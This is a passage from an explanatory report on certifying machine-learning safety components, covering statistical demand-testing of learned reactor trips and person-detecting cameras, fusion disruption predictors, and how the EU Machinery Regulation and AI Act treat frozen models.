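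An add-only camera can still do harm indirectly. Extra stops give operators a reason to bypass the whole system. A manager may shrink the scanner's field because "the camera covers that area now". The camera must be wired so that a fault in it cannot hold the scanner's stop circuit closed. This arrangement also cannot be used on a machine that is dangerous to stop.

The permissive arrangement uses two sensors and causes few unnecessary stops, but it protects people slightly worse than the camera alone. The robot keeps moving if either device misses the person, so the scanner can't make up for the camera's missed detections. This is the same as 2oo2 voting, or as letting the camera mute the scanner. A permissive camera therefore needs the same evidence as a camera that works alone.

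A company that uses the camera only to add stops, and claims no safety credit for them, needs little evidence about the camera's miss rate. If it wants to claim that the camera catches nine in ten of the people the scanner misses, it needs at least 29 successful trials in a row for 95 per cent confidence. Each trial has to involve a person the scanner actually missed. If the scanner misses one entry in 1,000, collecting 29 such trials in normal operation would take about 29,000 entries, so engineers would have to stage the trials.

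### How many demands support a claim

The same calculation gives the evidence needed for a learned trip. If a trip's true probability of failure on demand is p, it gets through n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the PFD is no higher than p, the company needs enough successes that a trip exactly at the limit would achieve them at most 5 per cent of the time:

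(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A failure during the test doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number of demands required.

| Failures in the test | Demands needed for a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ | Demands needed for a PFD of 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 598 | 4,792 |
| One | About 950 | About 7,600 |
| Two | About 1,260 | About 10,100 |

The company has to fix the length of the test in advance. If it kept testing after each failure until the results looked good, the confidence would be lower than 95 per cent.

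A trip needs a PFD far below the permitted value to have a good chance of passing. With half the permitted PFD, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 598 demands without a failure. With a tenth, the chance is 74 per cent.

Waiting for real demands is impractical because it would take about 6,000 reactor-years with either controller. The conventional controller causes 0.1 demands a year, and 598 are needed. The learned controller causes 0.8 a year, but 4,792 are needed because a higher demand rate requires a proportionally lower PFD. In both cases, the limit is one unstopped upset every 2,000 years, and demonstrating that the trip meets it takes three times as long.

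The network also gets only part of the PFD target, because the transmitters, the safety controller's hardware and the valves can fail too. In the SIL 3 design, they account for 4.69 × 10⁻⁴ of the permitted 6.25 × 10⁻⁴. That leaves 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ for wrong decisions by the network, and it takes about 19,200 demands to support that figure.

These test counts are manageable in a simulator. If each simulated upset takes ten minutes, one test rig can run 4,792 of them in 33 days and 19,200 in just over four months.

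### What counts as a demand

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the demands the trip will face in service. Suppose 2 per cent of real demands come from a contaminated feedstock that nobody thought to simulate, and the network misses all of them. Its PFD is then at least 0.02, which is four times the SIL 2 target and 32 times the SIL 3 target. Another million simulations of the other demands wouldn't reveal these failures.

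A learned trip differs most from a fixed limit in that its response may depend on what caused the high pressure. The 8 bar limit trips whatever the cause, so engineers don't have to list every cause before they can trust the logic. A network that combines temperatures, flows and compositions may respond differently to each cause, so the list of causes becomes part of the safety argument.

The tests must also be independent. A thousand slightly altered copies of one recorded upset are closer to one demand than to a thousand. Likewise, 4,800 video frames may show only one person walking for 160 seconds. Each test should run from normal operation to the stop, with realistic sensor noise and delays, because a correct decision that comes too late is a failure.

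Testing rare and difficult cases more often than they occur in service is a good way to find faults. To estimate the PFD, the team then has to weight the results by how often each case occurs in service. Those weights are often the least certain numbers in the calculation.

### Why a retrained model starts again

The 4,792 successes are evidence about one fixed set of parameters, and retraining can change any of the network's outputs. Rerunning the old tests can find new errors, but it doesn't restore the statistical claim if the developers have used those tests to improve the network. Choosing among several trained versions causes a similar problem. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that are all exactly at the PFD limit and puts each through a separate test at 95 per cent confidence. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The team should therefore choose its final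 version first and then test it on new demands that nobody involved in the training has seen.

With a good simulator, starting again may cost only a month on the test rig. Evidence from real demands is much harder to replace.

### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 are the usual sources for the claim that testing can't establish very high reliability. Ricky Butler and George Finelli studied life-critical software with targets around 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years, by the formula above. They also argued that redundant versions don't avoid the problem, because the benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and showing that they do would take just as much testing.

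Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the question through probability theory. If an observer starts with no particular opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, a standard calculation gives the system only an even chance of surviving another t hours. Anyone who claims far more than that must rely on earlier beliefs about the system, and those beliefs need their own evidence.

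A PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ is a far less demanding target than the 10⁻⁹ failures per hour discussed in these papers, which people sometimes cite as if they ruled out testing at any level. The 598 simulated demands are easy to run. The robot cell is closer to the limits of what testing can show. Its camera has to stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper edge of the PL d band, and showing that takes 3 million failure-free hours. A hundred identical cells running around the clock with the same frozen model would need about 3.4 years to collect them.

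Littlewood and Strigini's argument applies to the reactor in another way, because the safety claim for a trained network depends more on testing than the claim for a conventional trip does. Engineers trust a conventional trip partly because they can read its logic and know how its parts fail, so tests only have to confirm what they already have reason to believe. Those reasons are weaker for a trained network.

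### Certified cameras and learned person detection

Cameras have protected people around machines for years, but the safety claims of the well-known certified systems are based on measuring distance and volume, not on recognising people. These systems therefore don't support any supplier's claim that a learned detector is a small step from existing practice.

| System | How it detects people | Level | What carries the claim |
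|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz SafetyEYE | Three cameras locate objects that enter a protected space | PL d, SIL 2 | Geometry and redundant processing |
| Veo Robotics FreeMove | Several 3D cameras map which parts of the cell are occupied, empty or hidden | PL d, category 3, certified by TÜV Rheinland | Geometry, with hidden space treated as if someone could be there |
| SICK safeVisionary2, used on mobile robots | A camera measures distance from the travel time of light | PL c | Distance measurement within a fixed field |

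FreeMove applies this approach by slowing or stopping the robot when something that could be a person comes too close. If a large box hides part of the cell, the system treats the space behind it as though somebody may be there. It doesn't rely on recognizing what a person looks like, so an unusual jacket or posture can't make it miss someone in the way a trained classifier might. However, it sometimes stops the robot for objects and for empty space.

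Many mobile robots combine a certified scanner with cameras that use learned models. The cameras help the robot plan a path around people, while the scanner stops it if someone gets too close. The certificate covers the scanner's function, and the cameras' record is little evidence of whether they could replace the scanner. An assessor who sees "certified AI safety" in a brochure should ask for the certificate and check which function it covers, which version of the model was tested, and whether the function would still reach its safety level if the learned part gave the worst possible output. If it would, the safety claim doesn't depend on the learned part.

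In April 2025, a representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission's expert group on machinery that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems (minutes of the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2025).

### Disruption predictors in fusion experiments

Fusion research has gone further in letting learned components trigger protection. A tokamak holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses confinement, and the resulting heat and mechanical forces can damage the machine. If a warning comes early enough, the control system can inject gas or frozen pellets to spread the energy and reduce the damage, but this also ends the experiment.

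| Tokamak | Learned component | What it did | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDEX Upgrade, Germany (2002) | Neural network trained on 99 discharges that ended in disruptions | Triggered the injection of pellets | Predicted most disruptions in offline tests on about 500 discharges |
| JET, Britain (2013) | APODIS, a set of classifiers that evaluated seven signals every 32 milliseconds | Gave alarms in real time | Detected 98.36 per cent of disruptions over 991 discharges, on average 426 milliseconds ahead |
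| EAST, China (2021) | Random forest, a combination of many decision trees | Triggered the injection of neon in dedicated experiments | Took about 250 microseconds per prediction and mitigated the disruptions |

JET's figures can be compared with a SIL. APODIS missed 1.64 per cent of disruptions, a PFD of about 0.016. That is within the SIL 1 band but about three times too high for the reactor with its conventional controller. The true PFD could be higher, because the average warning of 426 milliseconds may include some alarms that came too late for the gas to arrive. APODIS also gave false alarms in 0.92 per cent of cases. An experiment with short discharges can tolerate losing one occasionally, but a chemical plant that stopped as easily would lose a great deal of money.

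APODIS also provides some evidence against the objection that a learned component fails as soon as conditions change. Its developers trained it only on data from when JET had a carbon wall, and it still worked after JET replaced that wall with a metal one. This is only one case, so it doesn't show that APODIS would still work after another change.

The predictors protect equipment, and the published results are research results without a SIL claim. The predictors also benefit from a large supply of real demands, which the reactor lacks. A research tokamak can have hundreds of disruptions in a campaign. Larger machines will be able to tolerate far fewer, so their predictors will have to rely more on simulation and on data from other tokamaks. A learned trip at the reactor would be in much the same position.

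### Does the Machinery Regulation cover a frozen model?

EU law also requires third-party assessment of some learned safety components for machines. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a page from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that always need this assessment, two of which concern machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Item 6 covers machines with such systems built in, if nobody has sold the system separately.

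The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out these assessments. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a set of slides from the German machine builders' association VDMA, describes three procedures. The notified body can examine a sample of the product before series production, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine a single unit, which would suit a one-off robot cell.

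The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) doesn't specify whether a model that learned during development but stays fixed in service counts as "self-evolving". Almost every learned component a safety engineer would consider is of this kind. Recital 55, in the Regulation's introductory text, comes closest to an answer. It excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition because it can no longer learn. Whether it meets the second is debatable, because developers trained its behaviour instead of programming it.

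Several publications conclude that frozen models are outside items 5 and 6. They include *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), from the Austrian industry association Metalltechnische Industrie, and *MVO und Product Compliance* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke. *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), from TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing companies, agrees but regards the exclusion as a gap in the law.

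Intertek (2025), a certification company, takes the opposite view. It argues that the risk comes from behaviour that emerged in training, whether or not training continues, and that a frozen neural network in a safety system would therefore generally count as self-evolving. Intertek would gain business if this were correct, although that doesn't make the argument wrong. Gorenflos López sees many gradations between recital 55's two extremes and hopes official guidance will settle the question.

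The wording favours the narrow reading. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, there would be little reason for the law to mention both. Recital 32 also refers to risks during a product's lifecycle from an "intended evolution of its behaviour", which suggests change after the sale.

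The law's purpose supports Intertek's reading. Recital 54 justifies third-party assessment by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and freezing a network doesn't reduce its opacity or its dependence on data. The narrow reading would also, oddly, apply the strictest legal procedure mainly to products that good practice already discourages, because ISO/IEC TR 5469 tells developers to finish training before a component enters a safety function.

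The Commission's machinery group planned to have a guide to the Regulation ready by 20 January 2027, but the Commission told the group's members that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) lists a recommendation sheet, number 00.513, on items 5 and 6. A manufacturer with a frozen model should read that sheet and ask a notified body for a written opinion before completing the design.

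The dispute matters less for many person detectors, because Part B of the same annex lists protective devices that detect people, whether or not they use machine learning. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. The Commission confirmed to the machinery group that late standards don't create an exemption. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation were not yet available. A learned detector sold as a separate safety component will therefore probably need assessment by a notified body, even if its model is frozen.

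The dispute matters most for built-in systems. If the builder of the robot cell trains its own detector and never sells it separately, item 6 may be the only provision that requires outside assessment. On the narrow reading, the builder could assess the frozen detector without a notified body, but the cell would still have to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements.

### How the AI Act now treats machinery

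Until 27 July 2026, a learned safety component in a machine could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the full high-risk rules of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus took effect that day. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, it moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's articles still apply directly.

The requirements are meant to return through the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial copy of the relevant provisions, shows that the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Regulation's Annex III. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, a manufacturer can use the ones written for the AI Act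 to show conformity.

This leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies, possibly without the new requirements. The regulation already has some rules for self-evolving systems. According to TÜV AI.Lab's summary, these include keeping a system within defined limits, recording its safety-related decisions and making it possible to correct it. But they apply only to self-evolving behaviour, so the same question arises about frozen models.

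The new requirements may not resolve it either. Under the AI Act, a component of this kind is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product has to undergo third-party assessment. If a frozen, built-in detector needs no such assessment, it isn't high-risk, and the requirements due in 2028 won't apply to it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would still treat a system as high-risk if its manufacturer avoided a notified body by following harmonised standards, as Part B allows. The draft predates the Omnibus, so the final version may differ.

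Process plants are in a different position because the Omnibus moved only machinery. The draft guidelines, for example, class AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown as a safety component of pressure equipment. TÜV AI.Lab found no mention of AI in the EU's pressure equipment directive, so a supplier of a learned trip for a reactor would have to look to the AI Act itself. If the equipment needs third-party assessment, the Act's high-risk rules for such products apply from 2 August 2028.

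The amended Act also gives designers a legal reason to keep learned controllers separate. Software used only to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The draft guidelines give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which counts as a safety component if the appliance's design allows a fault in the AI to cause carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. By the same reasoning, a reactor optimiser has a better case for staying outside the category if it has an independent trip behind it. This isn't certain, because the optimiser still raises the demand rate on the trip, and the draft describes endangerment as an increase in hazard.

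### Objections to the exception, and to the ban

The German accident insurers' journal DGUV Forum (2025) states that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI is safe, because tiny changes in conditions can sometimes greatly affect a decision. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes in *Sichere Maschinen* (2021) that manufacturers have to assess the risks of their machines, but designers of neural networks often can't explain a decision even afterwards.

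Both objections are convincing for a camera in a busy yard, but less so for a small network with a few bounded inputs. A statistical test can estimate how often a component fails without an explanation of each decision, although it can't show which untested situation will cause the next failure. Conventional devices have hidden design faults too, as the switch at Buncefield showed. That is a reason to test them properly, and it doesn't lower the standard for learned components.

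Manufacturers worry more about the certification procedure. In comments on an earlier proposal for the Regulation, euRobotics, a European robotics association, said mandatory certification would make AI in safety-related applications very complex to approve. Industry later asked to delay the notified-body assessments. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed this, arguing that a delay would increase uncertainty and probably lead to unsafe, non-compliant machines. It added that notified bodies can obtain accreditation before harmonised standards exist.

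ETUC has the better argument about the delay, because without standards a manufacturer's own assessment has no firmer basis than a notified body's and lacks an outside check. But the manufacturers have a valid complaint about what the bodies will measure. In April 2025 the CEN-CENELEC representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, so two notified bodies could demand very different numbers of tests for the same detector without either being clearly wrong.

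ETUC also considers the Regulation's annex clear about self-evolving machines. The disagreement among law firms, testing companies and certifiers suggests otherwise.

An add-only installation can help provide evidence for a learned detector, because the detector builds up a record while the conventional device still protects people. At the robot cell, the operator opens the door 320 times a working day. A learned camera aimed at the door would record 4,792 entries in 15 days, whereas the same number of demands on the reactor's trip would take thousands of years. Most of those entries would show the same few operators in the same work clothes and the same light, so the company would still have to stage rare cases, such as someone crouching behind a trolley or lying on the floor. On the scrapyard loader, even a camera that had passed only a modest test could prevent accidents now, as long as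 it can only add braking and nobody tells the driver to stop looking.
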